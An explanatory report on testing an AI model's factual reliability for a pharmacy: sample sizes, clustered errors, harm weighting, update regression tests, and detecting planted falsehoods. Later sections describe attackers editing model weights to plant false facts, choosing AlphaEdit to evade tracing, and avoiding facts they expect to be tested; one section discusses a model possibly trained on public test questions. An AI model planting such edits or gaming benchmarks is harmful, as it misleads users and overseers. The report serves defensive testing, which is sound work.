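| 0.1% | 2,995 | 22% |

The last column shows that an assistant with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would still fail the 299-answer test almost four times out of five. A longer test can allow an occasional error and still support a rate below 1%. With 473 answers, one error is allowed, and the same assistant would pass 32% of the time.

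The pharmacy has to choose the number before it starts testing. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule of 3 to conversations with AI agents, notes that the 95% figure is only approximate if someone checks after every conversation whether to stop. The rule also gives no assurance if the mix of requests changes, so an error-free test in July may not cover what customers ask in flu season.

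### Repeating one question

The same arithmetic applies to repeating a single question. If the assistant gets the paracetamol limit wrong one time in ten, it will pass all ten trials with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35. It takes 29 trials to bring that below 0.05. Ten trials are enough to catch an error that occurs half the time, since the chance of missing it is about 1 in 1,000.

Asking 29 times about each of 100 claims would take 2,900 answers. Even then, if the assistant got each of 20 claims wrong one time in ten, it would probably get about one of those 20 right all 29 times.

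An average score is a poor guide to how much individual results vary. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests whether models can operate particle physics software. In one experiment, ten models attempted the same 28 tasks five times. Each model's average score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the model passed on some runs and failed on others.

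Tests should use the same temperature, the setting that controls randomness, as the deployed system. Suppose the deployed assistant answers "4 grams" 60% of the time and "6 grams" 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always give the more probable answer and pass every trial, even though the deployed version would give 40% of customers the wrong limit. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can change the average score.

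Spreading the repetitions over several days also helps, because repetitions on a single afternoon could miss some causes of variation. *Ask Again* (2026), which measured how often repeated requests to three public AI services got the same answer, lists several possible causes besides the model's randomness. For example, the search tool may return different pages, or the provider may be running an experiment. The paper also cautions that a stable answer can be wrong, so agreement between repetitions doesn't replace an answer key.

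### Several wordings of one claim

The zero-failure rule assumes that answers are independent, but answers about the same claim usually aren't. If the leaflet an assistant relies on gives an outdated limit, the assistant will probably get most wordings of the question wrong. Suppose an organisation samples 30 claims from a long list and asks about each in ten wordings. If the assistant gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong for each claim, the 300 answers are no more informative than 30.

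Statisticians adjust for groups of m questions by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. The table applies this adjustment to the 300 answers. Its last column is approximate because it combines the adjustment with the rule of 3.

| Correlation between wordings (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent answers | Error rate that an error-free test rules out |
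|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The organisation can't estimate ρ from an error-free test, because all the answers have the same grade. It has to estimate ρ from an earlier test that had some errors, or count each claim only once to be safe.

When a test does have errors, Miller recommends a grouped (or clustered) standard error:

SE_grouped = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

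Here SE is the usual standard error, sᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the assistant tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose the organisation tests 100 claims in five wordings each, and the assistant gets every wording right for 90 claims and every wording wrong for ten. The accuracy is 90%. The usual standard error, which treats the 500 answers as independent, is 1.3 points. Grouping the answers by claim raises it to 3.0 points, the same as for 100 independent answers.

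Miller gives a real example of a test with 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, since Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals unreliable for small samples.

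Repeated grading similarly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times on one benchmark. The ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, so asking the same judge ten times is a poor substitute for adding another grader.

#### Wordings as the sample

If the pharmacy instead wants to know how often customers who ask about paracetamol will get a wrong limit, it needs to sample from the ways they might ask. One error-free answer to each of 299 wordings, drawn at random from customers' questions, supports an error rate below 1% for the paracetamol claim. Getting 299 error-free answers to a single wording supports that conclusion only for that wording.

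New wordings are also better than repetition at finding errors that depend on details of the question. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues gave three models school maths problems with many different names and numbers. In one type of problem, about 82% of an OpenAI model's errors occurred in versions where 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. The researchers took the majority answer from many attempts at each problem, so these errors were mostly consistent rather than occasional. A pharmacy that only repeats a question about a customer who has taken six tablets could miss an error that occurs only when the customer has taken five.

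Kim and colleagues tested models with fewer answers by sampling more of the inputs that tend to cause errors, then giving those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, their method needed 156 times fewer answers than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. They also used it to show that one model failed 2.4 times as often as another, although both were more than 99.9% accurate.

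### Weighting claims by harm

An error rate counts all errors equally. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 20 programs that an OpenAI model wrote from the same instructions for a statistical analysis. Three didn't run. Eight gave reasonable results, but two others ran and were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Measuring only how many programs ran would have counted those two, the worst of the 20, as successes.

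One way to include harm is to estimate

H = Σ qᵢeᵢhᵢ

where qᵢ is how often customers ask about claim i, eᵢ is the assistant's error rate on it, and hᵢ is a score for the harm from one error. Suppose customers ask 200 times a month about the paracetamol limit and 200 times about the flavour of a cough syrup. The pharmacist gives errors about the limit a harm score of 1,000 and errors about the flavour a score of 1.

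Version A of the assistant gets the limit wrong 1% of the time and never gets the flavour wrong. Version B makes no errors about the limit in testing but gets the flavour wrong 20% of the time. Version A has a lower average error rate (0.5% against 10%) but a higher expected harm (2,000 a month against 40).

The figure of 40 assumes that version B never gets the limit wrong. If the pharmacy has only 299 error-free answers as evidence, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, and the harm could be about as high as for version A. The harm scores are also rough judgments that pharmacists may disagree about. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding where to add questions than for deciding whether to release the assistant.

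### When one failure should block release

A weighted average still lets good results on some claims offset a dangerous error on another. If the pharmacy collects 300 answers on each of 100 claims and the only wrong answer is one that misstates the paracetamol limit, overall accuracy is 99.997%. The best estimate of the error rate on that claim is 1 in 300, so if 10,000 customers a year ask about it, about 33 would get a wrong limit.

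One error on a critical claim, once a person has confirmed it, should therefore block release, whatever the average. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Possible harm from an error | Requirement for release |
|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | No errors in one answer to each of 299 wordings |
| Harm that a customer can recover from | No errors in one answer to each of 59 wordings |
| Inconvenience | At least 90% of answers right |

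Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence an error-free test provides. With 520 questions, an error-free result is nearly 14 times as likely if the error rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it does little to distinguish those two rates. Kaur also points out that an error-free test can't show that a model will never produce a harmful output, although reproducing such an output does show that the model can produce it.

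After a failure, the pharmacy should look for the cause, fix it and run the full test again with new wordings. Rerunning the test until the assistant passes would defeat the purpose of testing. An assistant with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-answer test on a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

A rule this strict may block an assistant that many people would consider very good. If the assistant errs once in 1,000 answers on each of 20 critical claims, testing 299 answers per claim will turn up about six errors in total. But if customers ask about those claims 10,000 times a month, about ten answers a month will be wrong about something that could seriously injure the customer. The pharmacy might do better to have its software display approved leaflet text whenever it recognises such a question. The pharmacy would then mainly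 have to test whether the software recognises those questions.

### Testing after a model update

When the hosting company replaces the model, the pharmacy should rerun the test and compare the two versions' answers question by question. The rule for critical claims still applies. McNemar's test can show whether overall accuracy has changed.

Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If overall accuracy hasn't changed, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's statistic is

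(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In Sheng and Lu's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, b was 277 and c about 259. The statistic is 0.6, so there is no good evidence of an overall decline.

With few flips, an exact version of the test is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) treats each flip as a coin toss and calculates the chance of at least as many losses as were observed. With no gains, that chance is 1/32 (about 3%) for five losses and 1/16 (about 6%) for four. Four losses are therefore not significant at the 5% level, but the pharmacy would still have four claims to fix.

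If the test has several wordings per claim, the flips aren't independent, so the pharmacy can give each claim a single pass or fail before counting. *evalci* (2026) offers Python software for paired and grouped comparisons.

#### Harmless flips

Kübler and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 twice with identical settings on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model flipped up to 2.8%. Results can flip even at a temperature of zero because computers round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, which is occasionally enough to change a word in the output.

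They also found that two forms of 8-bit compression had almost the same churn, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the one with 9.0% significantly lowered accuracy, by 0.79 points. They therefore criticise Dutta and colleagues for using churn to judge whether a model has become worse. The criticism seems right for overall accuracy, but a pharmacy still needs the list of flips to check its own claims.

For the same reason, the pharmacy shouldn't follow their suggestion to drop questions whose answers rarely flip. Dropping them saves money when the aim is to detect a general decline. But even if the answer to the paracetamol question has never flipped, the pharmacy needs to know if an update changes it.

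#### Showing that two versions are equivalent

A small enough test will rarely detect a difference between two versions even when there is one, so finding no difference doesn't show that they are equally accurate. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The pharmacy sets a margin m, such as 2 points, before the test, and the new version passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the net change lies entirely between −m and +m.

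Singh gives the number of questions needed as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)·√d/m)²

where d is the disagreement rate (the churn). The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing a version whose accuracy differs by the full margin to 5%. Singh includes the 0.842 to give two equally accurate versions an 80% chance of passing, but the real chance is about 60%, because a chance gain can fail the test as well as a chance loss. An 80% chance requires 1.282 in place of 0.842, which raises the number of questions by about 39%.

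In Singh's survey of compressed models, the median disagreement rate on MMLU was 14%. At that rate, Singh's formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points, or about 3,000 with the larger constant. With the smaller constant, halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 8,656, and widening it to 3 points reduces it to 962.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is harder than MMLU, but Singh's formula gives only 749 questions for a 2-point margin because the median disagreement rate on GPQA was 4.8%. A pharmacy with 100 independent questions and a 5% disagreement rate would need a margin of about 6.5 points for an 80% chance of passing.

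These figures assume that the two versions have exactly the same true accuracy. If the new version is really 1 point worse, it is only 1 point from the limit of a 2-point margin, and at MMLU's disagreement rate the test would need about 8,700 questions for an 80% chance of passing. Among the 309 newer comparisons in Singh's survey, 17.2% passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin and 6.1% showed a significant difference. In 77.7%, the test was too small to establish equivalence or a difference.

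Passing an equivalence test still doesn't show that the updated model gets a specific claim right. With 2,164 questions and a disagreement rate of 14%, about 300 answers flip between right and wrong. If the two scores are equal, about 150 of those flips are new errors. The paracetamol limit could be one of them, so the pharmacy should rerun its questions about critical claims after every update.

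## Finding wrong facts that nobody listed

A targeted test gives no information about claims missing from the claim list. Suppose the pharmacy's leaflets contain 5,000 checkable statements and its list covers 100 of them. If the model has one statement wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the test has a 2% chance of covering it. If someone planted the error, the chance may be close to zero, because they can avoid the facts they expect the pharmacy to test. For example, an attacker could leave the paracetamol limit alone and change the advice about St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can stop the contraceptive pill from working.

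Several methods can find errors that nobody listed. Some look for false statements of any origin, while others only look for signs that someone has changed the model.

### Follow-up questions

An examiner who hears a student mention antiviral drugs might ask about those drugs next. Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, automates this kind of questioning. The tester supplies only a subject, such as medicine, and the software does the rest:

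1. It divides the subject into starting topics.
2. For each topic, it finds a fact in an outside source and writes a question about it.
3. The model under test answers, and a second model, the evaluator, checks whether the answer contains the fact.
4. If the answer is correct, the software picks out a concept the answer mentioned and asks a more specialised question about it.

For example, if an answer about paracetamol overdose mentions the antidote acetylcysteine, the next question might be about that drug, which the pharmacy may never have listed. Each level has 30 questions. The first six levels use Wikipedia, and later ones use professional guidelines and research papers.

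The score measures how deep a model stays correct. If A(d) is its accuracy at level d, its survival at that level is

S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d)

and its depth score is the sum of S(d) over all levels. A model with accuracies of 80%, 50% and 50% has survival of 80%, 40% and 20%, which gives a score of 1.4. Testing stops when survival falls below 20%.

Sheppert tested five commercial models on four subjects, and scores ranged from 3.45 to 7.55 levels. Accuracy was 92–100% on the first three levels but 17–77% on levels seven to nine. At those deeper levels, one model got 62% right on quantum computing and 20% on medicine. No evaluation cost more than $6.

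The published scores don't quite fit the method as described. One model reached level 11 in constitutional law, but its accuracies imply survival below 6% by level 9, so testing should have stopped by then. The scores also depend on the evaluator. When three models graded the same 100 answers, they all agreed on only 77, although the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

A pharmacy would find the list of wrong answers more useful than the depth score. A person should check that list, and the pharmacy could use its own leaflets as the source. DepthCharge drops a line of questioning when the model gets an answer wrong, but a pharmacy should continue it to look for related errors. Because the questions follow what the model mentions, they will miss a false fact that no earlier answer leads to.

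#### Models that question one another

In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write questions for one another over 3,600 rounds. The questioner sees how its opponent did on earlier questions, then writes a new one with an answer and a way to verify it. Three judge models must all accept the question before the opponent receives it.

Models that answered well did not always write good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. Some of the questions rejected across the tournament came with calculations that contradicted the supplied answer.

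Errors tended to recur within a field. After failing in a field such as natural science, a model got 31.4% of the same opponent's new questions in that field wrong, compared with 7.1% in fields where it had not failed. With questions from a different opponent, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%. Part of this gap probably reflects differences in general ability, because weak models fail often in every field and the tested models' accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 98.6%. Still, one wrong answer about a medicine seems a good reason to ask more questions about it.

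DepthCharge has an advantage over LivingArena for checking facts because its answers come from outside sources. In LivingArena, the questioner supplies the answer key, so a false statement can pass as correct if the questioner and the judges all make the same mistake.

### Asking for everything the model can state

A tester can also avoid choosing questions by prompting the model to list all the facts it has about a subject. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. The model lists the facts as short statements, each linking the subject to one other item. For each subject, the researchers also collected the Wikipedia article and about 15 other web documents.

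The main experiments covered 500 of the subjects and checked a sample of 1,000 statements from each model. A search tool finds the ten most relevant passages for each statement, and a judge model uses them to label the statement as supported, contradicted or neither. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the passages support. Recall is the share of the facts in the reference documents that the model's statements cover. The table shows six of the 20 models.

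| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |

The passages did not support 15.6% of GPT-5.4's statements, but some of these may be true, because the figure includes statements that the passages neither confirmed nor contradicted. The method also misclassifies some statements. When Giordano and Razniewski tested it on statements taken from the Wikipedia articles themselves, it classified only 91.5% as supported, and it still classified 2.2% as supported after they swapped in wrong details.

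If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on GPT-5.4's statements, about 8% of those statements are false. This correction is rough, because it would put GPT-5 Nano's share of true statements slightly above 100%.

The low recall is a bigger problem for finding planted falsehoods. Even the best model left out about two thirds of the reference facts, and a model could easily leave out a planted falsehood too. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Asking for longer lists raised its recall from 20.7% to 27.4%, but precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%.

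The researchers also made up 100 things, such as the National Archive of Future Events, and asked the models about them. GPT-5.4 produced statements for 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A pharmacy could try the same with invented medicines, since a customer who misremembers a brand name may ask about a medicine that doesn't exist.

Suppose the pharmacy asks the model about each of its 300 products and gets 20 statements per product. If the leaflets don't support 15% of the 6,000 statements, a pharmacist has 900 to read. Starting with those that contradict a leaflet would make the job more manageable.

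### Comparing the model with a trusted version

If the pharmacy trusts the September version of its model, it can ask both that version and the October version thousands of questions, then read every answer that differs. This doesn't need an answer key, so the questions can cover far more than the claim list. The pharmacy still has to separate real changes from harmless variation. In one experiment with Llama 3.1, 1.3% of answers changed even between identical runs. At that rate, about 130 of 10,000 answers would differ even if the model hadn't changed.

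When two models answer the same question, disagreement is more informative than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that tried a second model because it might cost less, and its output exposed a wrong translation that had already passed. The paper treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness because models share training data. Agreement between two versions of one model is even weaker evidence. If both give the same outdated aspirin rule, comparing them won't reveal the error.

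#### Comparing long answers

Some changes appear only in longer text. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding them. Two versions of a model answer the same prompts. A separate language model proposes a description of how the answers differ, and another uses that description to guess which version wrote new answers. The method keeps the description if the guesses are right more often than chance would explain.

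The researchers tried this on a Llama 3 model after ten ROME edits. A standard set of yes-or-no questions showed almost no change, but the longer answers often drifted towards politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had involved Tirana, Albania's capital.

A tester who knew nothing about the edits would therefore have had a clue about where to look. But the method found a side effect, not the altered fact, and a single careful edit might not produce a side effect like this. Pope and colleagues also warn that the results depend on the prompts and that the method can miss rare failures.

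#### Amplifying the difference in probabilities

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, get closer to the planted facts themselves. They start both models with almost no text, such as the word "The", and generate a continuation one token at a time. Each token x gets the score

(1 + β) log p_new(x) − β log p_old(x)

where p_new and p_old are the two models' probabilities and β is usually 1. The method ignores tokens that the new model considers very unlikely.

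Suppose the old model gives 350 °F a probability of 0.5 as the temperature for baking a cake, and 450 °F a probability of 0.01. After training on false text, the new model gives them 0.4 and 0.2, so the right temperature is still more likely. With β at 1, the score corresponds to p_new²/p_old, which is 0.32 for 350 °F and 4 for 450 °F. This makes the false temperature 12.5 times as likely to appear as the right one.

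Brzozowski and colleagues tested five sets of false facts in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, making 20 cases. In each case, a model summarised 50 generated texts and a grader compared the summary with the planted facts. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 in 16 cases. A grade of 4 requires the summary to include at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method that compares the models' internal activations. That method averaged 2.42 and usually recovered only the general topic.

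The false facts in these tests came from many documents about one subject, which makes them easier to find than one false sentence in a large, varied training set. The method might also miss a ROME edit, because the edit mainly affects text about its own subject and the method doesn't start from a subject. The tester also needs every token's probability from both models, which many companies don't provide.

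The method also recovers things that aren't planted facts. A fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing because the model that wrote the training documents had used the name repeatedly. In a related approach, *Diff Mining* (2026) uses small probability shifts on unrelated text to find words connected with what a model learned in fine-tuning.

Looking inside the models may reveal changes that never appear in their output, but it can also produce false alarms. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), neither of two comparison methods found that a model had learned to assume its user was female. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that tools for comparing internal features can label a feature as new when fine-tuning has only changed how the model represents it.

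### Signs of editing inside the model

Edits can leave traces that a tester can look for without a trusted copy of the model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained a classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. For each fact, the classifier uses the model's internal vector at the end of a prompt and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. It needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited.

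In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the same researchers also tried to work out the planted answer from the edited weights alone, without knowing the question (tracing), and to get the model to give its original answer again (reversing). The table shows the range of results across models for each editing method. Detection results are F1 scores, which here combine the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. A dash means the researchers report no test.

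| Editing method | Detection (F1) | Planted answer traced | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 91–99% | 63–95% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 66–91% | 55–75% |
| MEND | 54–81% | over 99% | over 70% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | – | 2–3% | 64–81% |

When edits are rare, most of the facts the classifier flags could be false alarms. In the best ROME result, it caught 97.4% of edited facts, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged were edited. The test sets seem to have contained about as many edited facts as unedited ones, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. If the pharmacy checked 5,000 statements and only one was an edit, it would get about 70 false alarms. For one set of MEMIT edits to the same model, the same calculation gives about 1,000.

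The classifier also needs a prompt for every suspected fact, so it will miss a wrong fact that nobody thought to check. The tester has to know which editing method the attacker probably used and have access to the model's internal vectors or probabilities. Classifiers trained on an original model worked about as well on a fine-tuned version of it, which helps when the tester has no examples of edits to the fine-tuned version.

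#### Tracing and reversing an edit

Tracing doesn't require guessing the fact. The researchers trained part of a model on 600 edited weight matrices to output the planted answer when given a matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. For the paracetamol edit, the output might be "6 grams", without the word "paracetamol". A pharmacist could then search for questions that the model answers with "6 grams".

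The near-total failure with AlphaEdit is a serious limitation because an attacker who wants to avoid tracing could choose that method, which makes the planted answer less prominent in the weights.

To reverse an edit, the researchers write the edited matrix W′ as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector, and the numbers σ₁, σ₂, … get smaller. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, which is often large enough to dominate the first few terms, so removing those terms removes most of the edit. In GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, removing 11 terms restored the original next token for 94.5% of edits. In Qwen2.5, the highest rate was 62.9%, and the planted answer remained in about a quarter of cases.

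This method can also help detect edits when no specific fact is suspected. As the researchers varied the number of removed terms from 0 to 15, an unedited GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations of unrelated text, while edited copies gave 2.46. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 (1.36 against 1.84). A pharmacy could rerun its questions after removing the terms and review the answers that changed, though some answers that had not been edited would probably change too.

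*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes edits to weights as difficult to reverse without the original model. That seems too pessimistic for ROME edits to the older models, but reasonable for MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, where reversal recovered at best 55% of the original answers.

Other work suggests that the original fact often remains in the weights after an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found a single set of weights that, when switched off, made models prefer the original answer for 68–82% of the ROME and MEMIT edits that were not used to find the set. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a short prefix to put before each question, without changing the weights. Across five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, the prefix restored the original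 answer for 80% of facts it had not been trained on. A version made of ordinary text did so for 49%.

A tester could ask each question with and without the prefix and investigate any answers that differ. But training the prefix requires a set of known edits and the model from before those edits, and a tester who has that earlier model can compare it directly with the edited one. The prefix also changed answers from models that nobody had edited, often for the better, so a different answer doesn't prove tampering.

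These detectors look for direct edits to weights, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves changes made by fine-tuning to future work. The detectors are not designed to find false statements learned in the original training. They may also flag a legitimate correction, because an edit that fixes a dose leaves the same kind of trace as one that falsifies it.

### Checking where the weights came from

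If the hash of the downloaded weights matches the hash of the developer's original, the pharmacy doesn't have to guess which fact an attacker might have changed. The pharmacy should get the developer's hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there may be able to replace the hash too.

This check would have exposed the PoisonGPT upload. It is worth doing because public sites may not check the models they host. *Has this Fact been Edited?* points out that anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face with one line of code and no validation.

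A pharmacy that uses a model through a hosting company can't compute the hash itself. It has to ask which file the company started from and get a record of each later step, such as quantization. If a step produces exactly the same file every time, an auditor can repeat it and compare the results. Otherwise the pharmacy has to trust the company's account or compare the hosted model's answers with the original model's.

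A matching hash confirms only that the file is identical to the developer's, which may contain false or outdated facts that the model learned in training.

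## Targeted tests compared with broad capability evaluation

Several of the methods for finding unlisted errors need the model's weights or a trusted earlier version. An organisation with neither can still run a broad benchmark alongside its targeted test. The table compares the two kinds of test.

| | Targeted test | Broad benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass supports | The deployed system gets the listed claims right when people ask in ways like those tested | The model does well across many subjects, compared with other models |
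| What a failure shows | Which claim is wrong, but not why | The model is weak or damaged, in general or in one subject, but not which facts the deployment will get wrong |
| Cost | Experts have to write and check the questions | The questions already exist, and often the scores do too |
| Upkeep | Someone has to recheck claims whenever their sources change | The user has little to do, but the test becomes less useful as models improve |
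| Comparison between models | Covers only the models the organisation tests itself | Covers many models, if evaluators ran the test in the same way |
| Training on the test | Unlikely if the questions stay private | Hard to rule out if the questions are public |

A targeted test can also be large even when its list of claims is short. If the pharmacy wants 299 error-free answers on each of 50 critical claims, it needs 14,950 answers, more than the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set.

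Broad benchmarks also need upkeep. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old, and 42.9% even among those less than two years old. An organisation that tracks one benchmark for several years will probably have to replace it.

### What broad evaluation catches

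Suppose a fault in the hosting company's software makes a model lose 1% of its correct answers and changes nothing else. If the pharmacy's 100 claims are as vulnerable as any other facts, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the fault affects none of them. On MMLU's test set, a model that had answered 90% of the questions correctly would lose about 126 correct answers. Comparing its answers before and after the fault, question by question, would easily detect that many losses with no gains.

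The pharmacy's claims may also be less vulnerable than other facts. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight open models in seven ways. Four kinds of damage were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing whole layers. The other three were compression methods. At each level of damage, they measured how much of the model's above-chance ability remained on 16 short-answer tasks:

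c = (a − κ)/(a₀ − κ)

Here a is the accuracy after the damage, a₀ is the accuracy before it, and κ is the accuracy from guessing. If a four-option test falls from 85% to 73%, c is 48/60, or 0.8. They found that c fell roughly as

c ≈ exp(−nh)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. The kind of damage affected how fast a model declined, but tasks failed in much the same order. Within a model, the task fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90, and those under random damage and compression had a median of 0.875.

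Capitals of well-known countries survived longest, while MMLU's knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task. The paracetamol limit is probably more like a well-known capital than an MMLU question. A model could therefore still get a perfect score on a targeted test of such facts after its MMLU score had started to fall.

The study also gives reasons not to rely on the broad score alone. Within a task, models lost rare answers first, and Wang and Bagci warn that averages understate this loss because they mostly reflect common knowledge. Writing an answer was also more fragile than choosing one. At the median fragilities under compression, a model that keeps 90% of its above-chance ability to choose among options keeps about 86% of its ability to write the answer, and about 80% if it has to write it in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

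A pharmacy could add to its tests some obscure facts that its model currently gets right, such as the ingredients of a rarely sold remedy. The model would probably get these wrong before it got the paracetamol limit wrong, so they could serve as an early warning.

Wang and Bagci also used a compressed model's results on four tasks to forecast how much accuracy it would keep on 12 others. The forecasts were typically off by 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 for forecasts that assumed every ability declined equally. That is accurate enough to decide which subjects to check first, but not to establish whether the model still gives a particular dose correctly.

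The order of failure differed from model to model under one quantization method, GPTQ, and longer tasks such as writing code didn't reliably fail at the same point in the order. The study only tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its results don't apply to a single deliberate edit, which can change a common fact and leave rarer ones intact. Making many edits to one model can cause general damage, which a broad benchmark can detect.

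#### Reasoning

A broad set of benchmarks can also test abilities that a list of facts barely measures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models whose reasoning length users can adjust. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, the larger model scored 50.4% at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest, with the same weights. Its MMLU score rose only from 85.9% to 90.0%.

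A targeted test of stored facts alone would probably miss most of this difference. The pharmacy needs the model to do some reasoning, for instance when a customer has taken both tablets and sachets. It can write task questions for the combinations it thinks of, but a maths benchmark gives better evidence of how the model will handle others.

#### Comparing models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses broad benchmarks to place models from different companies on one scale. In its May 2026 report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

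p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software fits θ and δ to the results, and CAISI converts θ to a scale on which a score 200 points higher means three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would have had about a 75% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

No pharmacy could build a scale like this from its own claims. However, the formula gives each model a single capability score, and DepthCharge's rankings of models varied by subject, so a model with a lower overall score could still be better for medicines.

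### Training on the test

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

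One possible explanation is that the model had trained on public test questions or very similar ones. The evidence doesn't establish this, because PortBench also tests a different skill, and DeepSeek may have reported only the benchmarks on which its model did well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which makes it less likely that CAISI ran the model incorrectly.

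Keeping questions private helps with both kinds of test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that keeps test data away from developers, starting with models that process images as well as text. A pharmacy can do the same with its own questions at almost no cost. It should still check whether the company hosting the model trains on customers' requests, since that could expose the questions.

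### Whether a test measures what people take it to measure

A pharmacist who reads that a model scored 90% on MMLU may conclude that it will give good advice about medicines. Construct validity is the extent to which a test score supports such a conclusion. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts look for evidence of construct validity in the papers that introduced 445 benchmarks.

- 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
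- 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured it. The reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results.

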